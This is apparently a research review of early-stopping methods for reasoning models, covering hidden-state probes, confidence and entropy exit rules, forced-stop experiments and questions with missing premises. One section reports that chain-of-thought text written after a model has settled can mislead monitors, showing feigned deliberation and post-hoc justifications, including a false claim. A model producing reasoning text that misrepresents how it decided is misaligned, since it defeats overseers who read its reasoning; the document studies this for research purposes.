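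A model can settle on a wrong answer, and a probe trained to predict its final answer will then predict the wrong one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this kind of probe on Qwen3-8B in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

An answer can be readable from a model's hidden state before the model has settled on it. Just before a model writes "$800", its hidden state must contain what it needs to do so, whether that is its conclusion or a passing guess. In a synthetic logic task, Han, Kim and Jeon read a 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states immediately before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate that the model was about to mention 97% of the time. Another, trained on the final answer, was right 22% of the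 time, compared with 19% for guessing. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next one mentioned. The two experiments differed in too many ways to explain the reversal, but they suggest that a study of settled answers should also test for the next answer mentioned.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which three mid-sized models settle on an answer. They made each model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found the largest single jump in its confidence. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, this jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to become stable at one sentence. That sentence came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning in GPT-OSS, but only 13–23% of the way through in Google's Gemma 4. Stopping the models when trained probes detected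 the change shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

### Probes on new tasks and models

If a model had one general internal signal for whether its answer is right, a probe trained on one kind of problem should work on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Llama distillation. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, followed by the calibration error.

| Probe trained on | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
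|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe trained on logic ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME did, but its scores were off by an average of 31 points. An error that large would make a stopping rule based on a fixed threshold unreliable, even though the probe could still be used to pick which of two answers is more likely to be right.

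Studies of short question answering mostly find that probes transfer less well to new tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that correctness probes generally fail on new tasks because probes for different tasks rely on nearly separate parts of the hidden state. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three others. Training on three sets raised AUROC by 23 to 42 points for several models. This suggests that some of the signal is shared, but that one set of questions isn't enough to isolate it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) likewise finds that the error signal is encoded in largely different ways on two tasks.

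How well probes work on new questions also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much probes outperformed always guessing the most common label. On new sets of questions, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of that advantage, while those for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of it.

Probes that detect when a model has settled on an answer seem to transfer across subjects better than probes for whether the answer is correct. Scalena and colleagues trained their probes on MATH-500 and tested them on harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. The probes detected settling in 69–99% of chains, though in the worst cases they fired too early in about a fifth. The two kinds of probe were tested on different models with different methods, so the comparison is loose. Still, it makes sense that having an answer would look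 similar across subjects, while the signs of a wrong answer depend on the mistakes possible in each.

### Information present and information used

Researchers train a probe using labels that the model never sees, so the probe may find information that doesn't affect what the model does next. To test whether the model uses the information, they have to change the hidden state and see whether the model behaves differently. One method is steering, which adds the probe's direction to the hidden state or subtracts it while the model writes. Another is ablation, which disables a component.

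Yuan and colleagues tried to use their error signal to correct mistakes. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and strong steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. Replacing hidden states from wrong attempts with those from right attempts cut that model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two cut it to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Kirin also tried steering and several other methods, but none improved a model's answers. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) found a correctness signal in how hidden states change when a question interrupts the reasoning, but the interruptions didn't consistently improve answers.

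We can learn little about stopping from these failures, because the researchers were trying to repair the reasoning. A signal that can't repair the reasoning could still lead the model to stop. We need to know whether a stronger "this is right" signal makes the model stop sooner.

Two studies altered models' internal states to see how their reasoning changed. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) found a direction that separates solved from unsolved states in a model trained for a single task. Adding this direction made the model act as if it had found a solution, and disabling a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, stopped it from verifying its answers. The signal therefore helps control checking in at least one narrow model. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered hidden states towards or away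 from regions associated with the end of reasoning, which changed how long the models reasoned. This shows that internal activity affects reasoning length, but not that the activity reflects whether the answer is right.

The causal evidence that answers are settled early is stronger, at least in ordinary models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted the final answers of five instruction-tuned models before their reasoning began, with AUROCs above 0.9 on most of the tasks. Steering along the direction used for these predictions often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. In a reasoning model, however, steering rarely reversed the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool.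 They could read the decision before the reasoning began or very early in it, and steering reversed it in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test.

A probe could also sharpen the comparison of how soon a SAGE-RL model stops after right and wrong first answers. The probe would be trained on the original model and used to score those answers. If the SAGE-RL model stopped sooner after high-scoring answers than after low-scoring answers to the same problem, this would suggest that training had connected an existing signal to the stop token.

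### What this means for reading a chain of thought

People also read chains of thought to understand a model's decisions or catch misbehaviour. Text written after the model has settled on an answer can mislead them about when and how it decided. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about the term "New World Order". The probe is over 90% confident in the final answer from the start, yet the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. To a monitor that sees only the text, the model would appear undecided. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the final answer, which encourages relevant and mostly accurate text but gives the model little incentive to reveal when it has settled on an answer. They propose using probes alongside monitors that read the text.

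The reasons a model gives can also mislead. When Cox and colleagues steered a model into calling a false statement about sports plausible, its chain of thought supported the answer with the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Esakkiraja and colleagues also found that when a decision was reversed, the chain of thought often contained a justification for the new decision rather than objections to it. The researchers forced these changes, but the results show that a fluent argument can follow a decision it did not produce.

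Some late rechecking is more than theatre. In DeepSeek-R1's chains, expressions of doubt and changes of direction were less than half as common per step when the probe was highly confident throughout (0.020, against 0.045), so "Wait" does carry some information about the model's uncertainty. Later text can also affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers that GPT-OSS had written after settling on an answer, 28% of its answers changed. The model evidently still uses this text, even though the unaltered version would have left the answer as it was.

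## Interruption experiments: cutting the thinking short

A simple way to find out whether a model has thought enough is to stop it and ask for the answer. If the rest of its thinking is redundant, ending it from outside should cost no accuracy. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. The model writes a full chain and gives its answer.
2. The researchers cut the chain partway through and insert the stop token, often with a phrase such as "Final answer:".
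3. The model answers from the part that remains, and the researchers compare this answer with the original one and with the key.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* reports such a test of the 7-billion-parameter distillation on MATH-500. Given the first three quarters of each chain, the model kept over 90% of the answers it had originally got right. Given half, it kept about 75%, and given a quarter, nearly 50%. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut the chains of a 14-billion-parameter distillation to a fifth of their steps. The model kept 60.8% of its right answers on MATH-500 and 35.1% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond figure is weak evidence, because those questions have four options and blind guessing would preserve 25%.

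*Your Models Have Thought Enough* concludes that the later steps contribute little to correctness. But if a model solves 92% of the problems and then loses nearly a tenth of its right answers, its accuracy falls by up to nine points, though a few wrong answers turning right could offset part of the loss. A fixed fraction also can't serve as a stopping rule, because nobody can locate the three-quarter point of a chain until the model has finished it.

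The best place to cut varies from problem to problem. For about 75% of AIME 2024 problems, Yang and colleagues found at least one cut that gave the right answer. Choosing the best cut for each problem would have used 40% less computation and raised accuracy by 11 points. That choice requires the answer key and benefits from lucky guesses, as do Song and colleagues' hindsight stopping points. A usable method needs a signal available while the model is still thinking. Zhang and colleagues got theirs from a trained probe, but most early-exit methods use only the model's probabilities.

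### Confidence in a trial answer

Yang and colleagues treat the word "Wait" as a chance to stop. Their rule has three steps:

1. When the model writes "Wait", replace the word with a prompt for the final answer.
2. Let the model write a short trial answer. Note the highest probability it gives to any token at each position, and average these.
3. If the average is above 0.95, insert the stop token and let the model write its reply. Otherwise delete the trial answer, restore "Wait" and let the thinking continue.

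Suppose the model writes "800" as three tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The average is 0.98, so the model stops thinking. If the first digit had a probability of only 0.75, the average would be 0.90 and the model would keep thinking.

On MATH-500, this rule raised the 7-billion-parameter distillation's accuracy from 86.0% to 87.4% and cut its responses from 1,731 words to 975. Across four distillations, it shortened responses by 31–43% and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points, averaged over four tests. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) covers 11 models and 10 tests, and in it Yang and colleagues report chains 19.1–80.1% shorter and accuracy gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points. They concluded that the models "implicitly know when to leave early", ten months before Huang and colleagues made nearly the same claim.

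The accuracy gains in the first version probably come largely from a weak baseline. Without early exit, the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation scored 5.6% on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so most of its responses must have ended without a usable answer. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and in one of their examples the model checks its work in an endless loop and never answers. Early exit helps in such a run only by making the model answer. Like the truncated responses in the main TSearch experiment, these runs make full-length thinking look worse than it is.

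### Entropy after an inserted stop token

A trial answer takes several tokens to write. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, get by with the probabilities for one. At the end of each line of thinking, they append the stop token, usually followed by "Final answer:", and compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

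*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Suppose that early in a chain the model gives four possible first digits probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. If it later gives one digit 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.03 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.17.

The rule waits for the entropy to stop changing, whatever its level. After each line it updates a running mean, *M*, and then a running variance, *V*:

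*M* ← 0.8*M* + 0.2*H*

*V* ← 0.8*V* + 0.2(*H* − *M*)²

The model must stop when *V* falls below a chosen threshold. While *H* stays close to *M*, each update shrinks *V* by about a fifth, so ten such updates reduce it by roughly nine tenths. A model that has settled on a wrong answer will meet this condition as easily as one that has settled on the right one.

On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule used 12–22% fewer tokens than giving every problem the same token limit, at the same accuracy. It did about as well as a rule based on confidence in a five-token trial answer and used about a fifth as much compute. On GPQA-Diamond, Wang and colleagues report results only for problems that the model eventually solved. On many of the problems it never solved, the entropy didn't settle and the model used its whole budget, so the rule saved nothing on some of the problems where further thinking was least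 likely to help.

The entropy can come from a different model than the one doing the thinking. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three AIME problems, which saved at least a minute on each. This helps with commercial models that don't provide their probabilities. But if a small model can find a good stopping point by reading the chain, the information is in the text, and a successful exit doesn't show that the larger model had computed anything about its own progress.

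### How confidence changes over time

A single confidence reading can't distinguish a chain that is still exploring from one that is making no progress. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B's correct chains on AIME averaged 12,000 tokens and its wrong ones more than 25,000. Confidence in the trial answer usually rose early and stayed high in correct chains, but fluctuated in wrong ones.

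Their rule, CoDE-Stop, also takes a trial answer at each "Wait" and records the average probability of its tokens, *cᵢ*. It stops the model in either of two cases. The first is high confidence, with a threshold that climbs from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two steps. The second is a long record of instability. A step counts as unstable if

2*cᵢ* − *cᵢ*₋₁ < 0.55.

The left-hand side is the current confidence plus its latest change. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the result is 0.50 and the step is unstable. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the result is 0.80 and the step is stable. The rule adds up the weights of the unstable steps. Each weight is log(*T*/*Tᵢ*) + 1, where *T* is the current length of the chain and *Tᵢ* is its length at that step. At 4,000 tokens, an unstable step at token 500 has a weight of 3.1 and one that has just occurred has a weight of 1. When the total passes a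 threshold, τ, the model must answer.

Hosseini and colleagues compared this rule with the two described above on AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. They also made the full-length runs answer when they reached the limit, so that early exit had no unfair advantage. Each cell gives the average accuracy and number of tokens, including those in trial answers.

| Model | Full thinking | Fixed confidence threshold | Entropy | CoDE-Stop |
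|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% / 8,344 | 77.4% / 6,294 | 73.6% / 6,777 | 76.9% / 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% / 7,532 | 79.6% / 4,684 | 78.5% / 6,293 | 78.1% / 4,287 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Llama 8B | 66.0% / 7,514 | 64.2% / 6,292 | 62.5% / 6,824 | 63.3% / 5,848 |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2% / 5,729 | 72.0% / 4,830 | 70.5% / 5,417 | 71.3% / 4,622 |

All three rules lowered average accuracy on all four models. The fixed threshold lowered it by 1.0 to 3.7 points, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported gains. CoDE-Stop saved a further 4–8% of the tokens but lost another 0.5 to 1.5 points, so it is more a different trade-off than a clear improvement. Hosseini and colleagues chose the entropy rule's threshold using 20 AIME problems, and better tuning might improve its results.

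Confidence becomes less informative as the chain goes on, because it tends to rise in wrong chains too. In *GLOBE* (2026), average confidence in the trial answers stayed near 0.80 beyond 800 tokens, but the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 78% to 45%. Part of the fall is probably due to selection, since the easy problems have already exited by then. A rule that treats 0.80 the same way throughout will still accept a growing share of wrong answers. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), exits based on a single confidence reading were 44% accurate on hard mathematics, compared with 55% for full reasoning.

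A model can be unstable even after it has found the right answer. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of an AIME problem that asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The model finds the correct number, 5694, but keeps proposing it and checking for a larger one, repeating some phrases more than 230 times until it reaches 32,768 tokens. Stopping would have been sensible, because the extra checking wasn't helping.

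### The rank of the stop token

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SyncThink*, avoid trial answers altogether and watch where the stop token ranks among all the tokens in the vocabulary. They force a stop at token *t* if the rank is no greater than

*t* × exp(−0.8*H*),

where *H* is the entropy of the model's ordinary next-token probabilities, and a cap limits how loose the rule can become. At token 300 with an entropy of 2, the stop token must rank in about the top 60. With an entropy of 0.5 it need only be in about the top 200. The limit also rises in proportion to the length of the chain, so the rule is partly a timer.

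A stop token ranked 60th is a much weaker sign than the first-ranked stops in the Φ search. On BBH, a set of difficult logic and language tasks, Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of forced answers levelled off about 60% of the way through the chain, while the stop token's median rank was still around 1,000. They call this delay "cognitive lag" and conclude that the model has solved the problem but lacks the confidence to stop. The result also shows that the stop token's rank is a poor marker of when the answer becomes available.

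In their abstract, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 62.00% with 656 tokens, compared with 61.22% with 2,141 tokens for full reasoning. These figures are for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model alone, although the wording suggests an average over three distilled models. The detailed results give 671 tokens instead of 656.

| Test | Full reasoning: accuracy | Full reasoning: tokens | SyncThink: accuracy | SyncThink: tokens |
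|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.57% | 440 | 87.49% | 383 |
| MMLU | 61.15% | 1,676 | 59.10% | 643 |
| GPQA | 30.30% | 5,444 | 38.38% | 1,116 |
| BBH | 65.86% | 1,005 | 63.03% | 541 |

SyncThink's average gain comes entirely from GPQA, since it lost accuracy on the other three tests. The full-reasoning score on GPQA is suspiciously low. The same model scored 32.82% on GPQA with no reasoning, and *Your Models Have Thought Enough* reports 47.5% for it on GPQA-Diamond. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and allowed 8,192 tokens, so many of the long responses probably hit the limit. Without GPQA, SyncThink's average is 1.7 points below that of full reasoning. The tokens saved may justify that loss. Skipping the reasoning entirely lowered the four-test average by only 2.4 points, so there was also little accuracy to lose.

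### Training on interrupted chains

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* proposes Just-Enough Thinking, a method that uses interruption to produce training material. During reinforcement learning, the model first writes complete chains. The program then cuts them at several points, adds a sentence saying that the model has enough information, and has the model answer. Complete and shortened chains go into the same training group. Unlike SAGE-RL, which gets its short examples from a search and leaves the reward unchanged, Just-Enough Thinking also rewards brevity. Only correct responses earn the bonus, which falls linearly from the shortest correct response to the longest. If these have 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, a correct response of 3,000 tokens earns a bonus three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest.

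The ICLR abstract of *Your Models Have Thought Enough* highlights the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's results on an olympiad benchmark, where accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.6% and responses became 46.3% shorter. The important comparison is with DAPO, the reinforcement learning method that Just-Enough Thinking builds on.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
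|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 7,679 | 63.1% | 6,782 |
| DAPO | 46.6% | 5,822 | 63.4% | 5,361 |
| Just-Enough Thinking | 51.6% | 4,121 | 63.9% | 5,083 |

The additions clearly helped the smaller model. The larger one improved little over DAPO, scoring half a point higher and using 278 fewer tokens. The comparison also introduces the shortened chains and the reward for brevity together, so it can't show how much the model learned from the interruptions.

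On GSM8K, the smaller model's responses grew from 468 to 605 tokens and its accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.8%. It had apparently been thinking too little on these easy problems. Training also changed the smaller model's probabilities less than DAPO did, whereas SAGE-RL changed them more than plain GRPO did. A model can evidently learn to be briefer without a large change in how it writes, as we would expect if it could already produce short chains easily.

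### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

All these experiments assume that a model stops thinking when someone inserts the stop token. Yang and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B didn't do so reliably. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in four models on five tests. After a forced stop, a model may continue to reason in its answer and then write a second stop token. This never happened when the models stopped on their own, but with Yang and colleagues' exit rule it happened in 1.3% of responses from Qwen3-14B, 16.3% from the 14-billion-parameter distillation and 33.9% from QwQ-32B.

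The text before the second stop token looks like ordinary thinking. It contains nearly all of the "Waits", and it tends to be longer when the early exit removed more of the thinking (correlation 0.67). For the 14-billion-parameter distillation on MATH-500, second stop tokens were rare when the exit removed less than a fifth of the thinking, but appeared in about 40% of responses when it removed more than nine tenths.

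Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted stop token. As a model computes each new token, its attention mechanism weighs the earlier ones by giving each a score and converting the scores into weights that add up to 1. Koh and colleagues added a constant, α, to the stop token's score while the model wrote its answer. This multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by *e*^α. With α = 4, the factor is about 55, so a token that had 0.1% of the attention would get about 5%.

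For the 14-billion-parameter distillation, this reduced the share of responses with a second stop token from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 667. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Lowering the score often made the problem worse, and raising the scores of other tokens didn't clearly reduce it, so attention to the stop token does affect whether the model moves on to its answer. Other factors matter too, since in QwQ-32B the rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model also wrote second stop tokens in 60% of responses when it had to skip thinking, which suggests it learned the behavior in training.

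Simpler remedies worked about as well. Inserting the stop token twice reduced the rate to 4.4%. Adding a phrase announcing the answer just before the stop token reduced the rate to 0.1% and the average answer to 444 tokens. Forbidding the second stop token was counterproductive, as the model kept going without it, the average answer grew to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

Because of this continued reasoning, counting only the thinking can make the savings look much larger than they are. The next table also counts the answers, using Koh and colleagues' averages for Yang and colleagues' exit rule.

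| Model | Thinking: full → early exit | Saving | Thinking and answer: full → early exit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 5,635 → 4,157 | 26% | 6,404 → 5,216 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 14B | 4,156 → 3,262 | 22% | 4,703 → 4,514 | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,510 → 3,743 | 32% | 6,332 → 4,660 | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 4,868 → 2,707 | 44% | 5,504 → 4,989 | 9% |

For QwQ-32B, the saving falls from 44% to 9%. The totals still leave out the trial answers. However, Koh and colleagues allowed longer answers in the early-exit runs than the original method does, which may exaggerate the problem somewhat. With the phrase announcing the final answer, the 14-billion-parameter distillation would save 21% of all its tokens instead of 4%, so careful prompting can recover most of the loss. Hosseini and colleagues use a similar phrase, which probably protects their results.

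The effect on the evidence for redundancy is harder to correct for. When Koh and colleagues raised attention to the stop token, accuracy on the affected MATH-500 responses fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the continued reasoning had been necessary. Yang and colleagues' initial experiment used the same 14-billion-parameter distillation and removed four fifths of its reasoning steps. Of the right answers, 60.8% survived, but some may have survived because the model finished its reasoning after the cut.

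### What a confident trial answer shows

Interruption experiments give good support to the looser version of the signal sense. Partway through a chain of thought, a model can often give its eventual answer with high confidence, yet it keeps thinking if it isn't stopped. But that confidence comes partly from being asked for an answer. In ordinary thinking, the model computes probabilities for "Wait" and other possible next tokens, and it computes probabilities for a final answer only when prompted. A trial answer therefore shows what answer the model could give at that point, while readings of its hidden states are better evidence of what it has already computed.

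The stricter version, that the signal shows the answer is right, has less support. Confident trial answers are right more often than unconfident ones, but Hosseini and colleagues pooled different problems in this comparison, so the confidence may partly reflect how difficult each problem is. The same may be true of the probes.

Pooling also helps explain why a threshold can work on one task and fail on another. With the fixed threshold, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 96.4% on GSM8K, but from 65.2% to 56.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Nearly every answer is right on GSM8K's easy arithmetic, so stopping at a confident answer rarely causes an error, but on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions the model is often confident and wrong. The rule uses confidence as a proxy for *q*, the chance that the current answer is right, and the same confidence corresponds to a different *q* on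 each task.

The form of the answer also affects the confidence score. On a multiple-choice question the score may depend on a single letter, whereas most tokens in a program are predictable. If 19 tokens of a 20-token program are certain and the one that decides whether it works has a probability of 50%, the average is 0.975 and the answer passes. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem on programming tasks, where a higher threshold improved accuracy but made responses longer.

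Another difficulty with CoDE-Stop is that its instability total grows with the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues calculate that if a share *p* of the steps is unstable, the total after *K* steps is about 2*pK*. They therefore rescale τ for each test by its typical number of steps. For Qwen3-4B, τ ranges from 0.9 on GSM8K to 5.3 on AIME, and for the Llama distillation from 7.6 to 90.7. Estimating the typical number takes only a few sample runs, but it requires knowing in advance what kind of problem is coming. *Terminator*, which tries to learn the exit points instead, says the best chain length depends fully on both task and model. *When Is Thinking Enough?*, by Xiang, Ji and colleagues, calls most existing exit signals handcrafted and unreliable.

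## Tests beyond mathematics problems that have an answer

The six main tests in Huang and colleagues' study consist of mathematics problems with one checkable answer, and the model can consult only its own text while solving them. Outside these tests, some questions have no answer, and a software agent (a model that runs commands and edits files) can try out its work instead of thinking further.

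### Questions with a missing premise

A school word problem like "James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. How far does he run in a week?" can't be solved without the number of sessions. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary fact from each of 582 such problems and gave both versions to the models of the time. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones. It declined to answer or asked for the missing fact on only 16.5% of the incomplete ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, wrote about 200 tokens for either version and did so on 46.9% of the incomplete ones.

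Fan's group had another language model read every step of DeepSeek-R1's chains and mark any doubt that the problem could be solved. Doubt appeared in 95.5% of the chains, on average at the second step, yet the chains averaged 54 steps. Because these figures cover only the incomplete problems, early doubt is weak evidence that the model has detected the flaw. A model that began every problem by wondering whether it had enough information would score just as well.

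In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only reasoning chains that explicitly recognized that information was missing. Their questions covered mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis. They compared the original models with three remedies: a prompt to check first whether anything is missing, reinforcement learning that rewards correct abstention, and Judge-Then-Solve, which trains the model to decide whether the question can be answered before it starts solving.

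| Model and method | Incomplete questions: gap recognized | Incomplete questions: abstained | Complete questions: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 14B: original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B: original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
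| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The original models recognized the gap in about half of the cases but answered anyway in most of those. A prompt alone roughly tripled the abstentions, so the models had much of the ability without training. Judge-Then-Solve made the models act on nearly every gap they recognized, but it lowered their scores on complete questions by 4 to 5 points. Qwen3-30B recognized no more gaps with Judge-Then-Solve than with the prompt, and it still missed over a quarter of them.

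People seem to handle such questions more efficiently than models do. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in the time 83 people took over answerable and unanswerable questions. Four small reasoning models averaged 1,055 tokens on answerable questions and 1,261 on unanswerable ones, although the prompt told them that information might be missing and to stop as soon as possible if it was. The models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

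Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the models with a reward that falls as the text after that point grows:

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the chain, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, it earns 0.63. If it abstains after sentence 12, it earns 0.92. This training cut the chains on unanswerable questions to 591 tokens and raised the abstention rate by roughly 15 points (the abstract and the detailed results give slightly different figures), at a cost of about 3 points of accuracy on answerable questions. A reward for the outcome alone also increased abstention, but it left the chains at 1,170 tokens. The models had learned to give the right verdict without learning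 to reach it sooner.

Training only on problems that have answers can make models worse at handling problems that lack a necessary fact. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, scored models on 274 such incomplete problems, giving credit for asking for the missing fact, answering with a formula that leaves it open, or abstaining. Ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable problems raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37% to 65%, but its score on the incomplete problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on the incomplete problems fell from 29.2 to 5.3.

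SAGE-RL uses the same kind of training problem, so a model never earns a reward for objecting to the question. The training might teach it to give unsupported answers more quickly, though nobody seems to have tested this. The older part of the claim, that models have information about when to stop and don't act on it, extends to these questions. In one way the evidence is better than in mathematics, because the model explicitly writes the reason for stopping. But it does so only about half the time, and the right response is to abstain, which Huang and colleagues' methods never had to do.

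### Hard problems and abandoned approaches

Researchers use "underthinking" for two different failures. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (early 2025), which introduced the term for reasoning models, concerns models that drop a promising approach too soon and try another, often with the word "alternatively". It reports more switching on the harder problems of MATH-500 and in incorrect responses. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found the same two patterns when it counted hasty switches using a threshold of 100 tokens.

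A model that underthinks in this way gives each idea too little time but can still write far too much. According to a summary in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), wrong responses in the original work used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach 418% more often. As with other comparisons of right and wrong responses, part of the difference may reflect how hard the problems were.

The other failure is thinking too little overall. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for both this and overthinking. The easy part has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres are in a metre-long steel rod. A right answer with no thinking earns full credit, and the credit falls steadily to zero at 1,000 thinking tokens, so a right answer after 600 tokens earns 0.4. The hard part has 610 puzzles and competition problems, scored only on accuracy. The overall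 score is the harmonic mean of the two parts' scores, which is low if either score is low.

Qwen3-8B can run with or without thinking, and it scores poorly on the easy questions with thinking and on the hard ones without it. With thinking, it got 98.1% of the easy questions right but scored only 16.3 on that half because it spent an average of 1,588 tokens on them. It scored 47.7 on the hard half. Without thinking, it scored 95.8 on the easy half and 14.0 on the hard half. The overall scores are almost identical, at 24.3 with thinking and 24.5 without. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 71.1. These models are from 2025, and current ones may balance easy and hard questions better.

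Aggarwal and colleagues also tested six combinations of a method that shortens reasoning and a model, using two of the models that Huang and colleagues used. Five combinations lowered accuracy on the hard half. The largest loss was 13.1 points, from a method that cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on those questions by 65%. The exception was AdaptThink, a rival to SAGE-RL, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points. It also cut the 7-billion-parameter distillation's thinking on the easy half by 82%, but by only 37% outside mathematics. Aggarwal and colleagues did not test SAGE-RL, and its own tests are not enough to tell whether its savings would also shrink outside mathematics.

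The length of the thinking also depended on features mostly unrelated to whether the model had finished. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the thinking by about 42 tokens. Questions with numerical answers led to long chains of thought even when they asked for a simple fact. A model that stopped based on a reliable signal that it had finished should be less sensitive to these features.

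### How a search for confident chains can drop the right one

Path confidence, the average log-probability of a chain's tokens, could make underthinking worse. Suppose TSearch follows two chains on a hard problem (the figures here are invented). Chain A applies a familiar method that doesn't fit the problem, and averages −0.15 after 200 tokens. Chain B works towards an unusual method that does fit, but its early tokens average −0.35, so its path confidence is lower.

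Even if chain A continues with a token that has a probability of only 5%, its average slips only to

(−30 − 3.0)/201 = −0.164.

Even if chain B's next token is certain, its score can only reach −70/201, or −0.348. Both places in the search therefore go to continuations of chain A, which stops at token 300 with a wrong answer. If the search had kept chain B, which was the right chain, its steps might have become routine once it found its method. Another 1,800 tokens averaging −0.10 would have brought its score to −250/2,000, or −0.125, which is better than chain A's.

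The published results are somewhat reassuring. SAGE's accuracy gains were larger on the harder of its two tests, and The Decoder reports that training with SAGE-RL raised the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 6.2 points. In competition mathematics, the harm, if any, seems smaller than the benefit. But an average gain can hide problems that SAGE gets wrong and ordinary sampling gets right. To find them, researchers would need to look at problems that ordinary sampling solves mainly with long, hesitant chains. The claim is weakest on these problems, because a short, confident chain may never have reached the difficult part.

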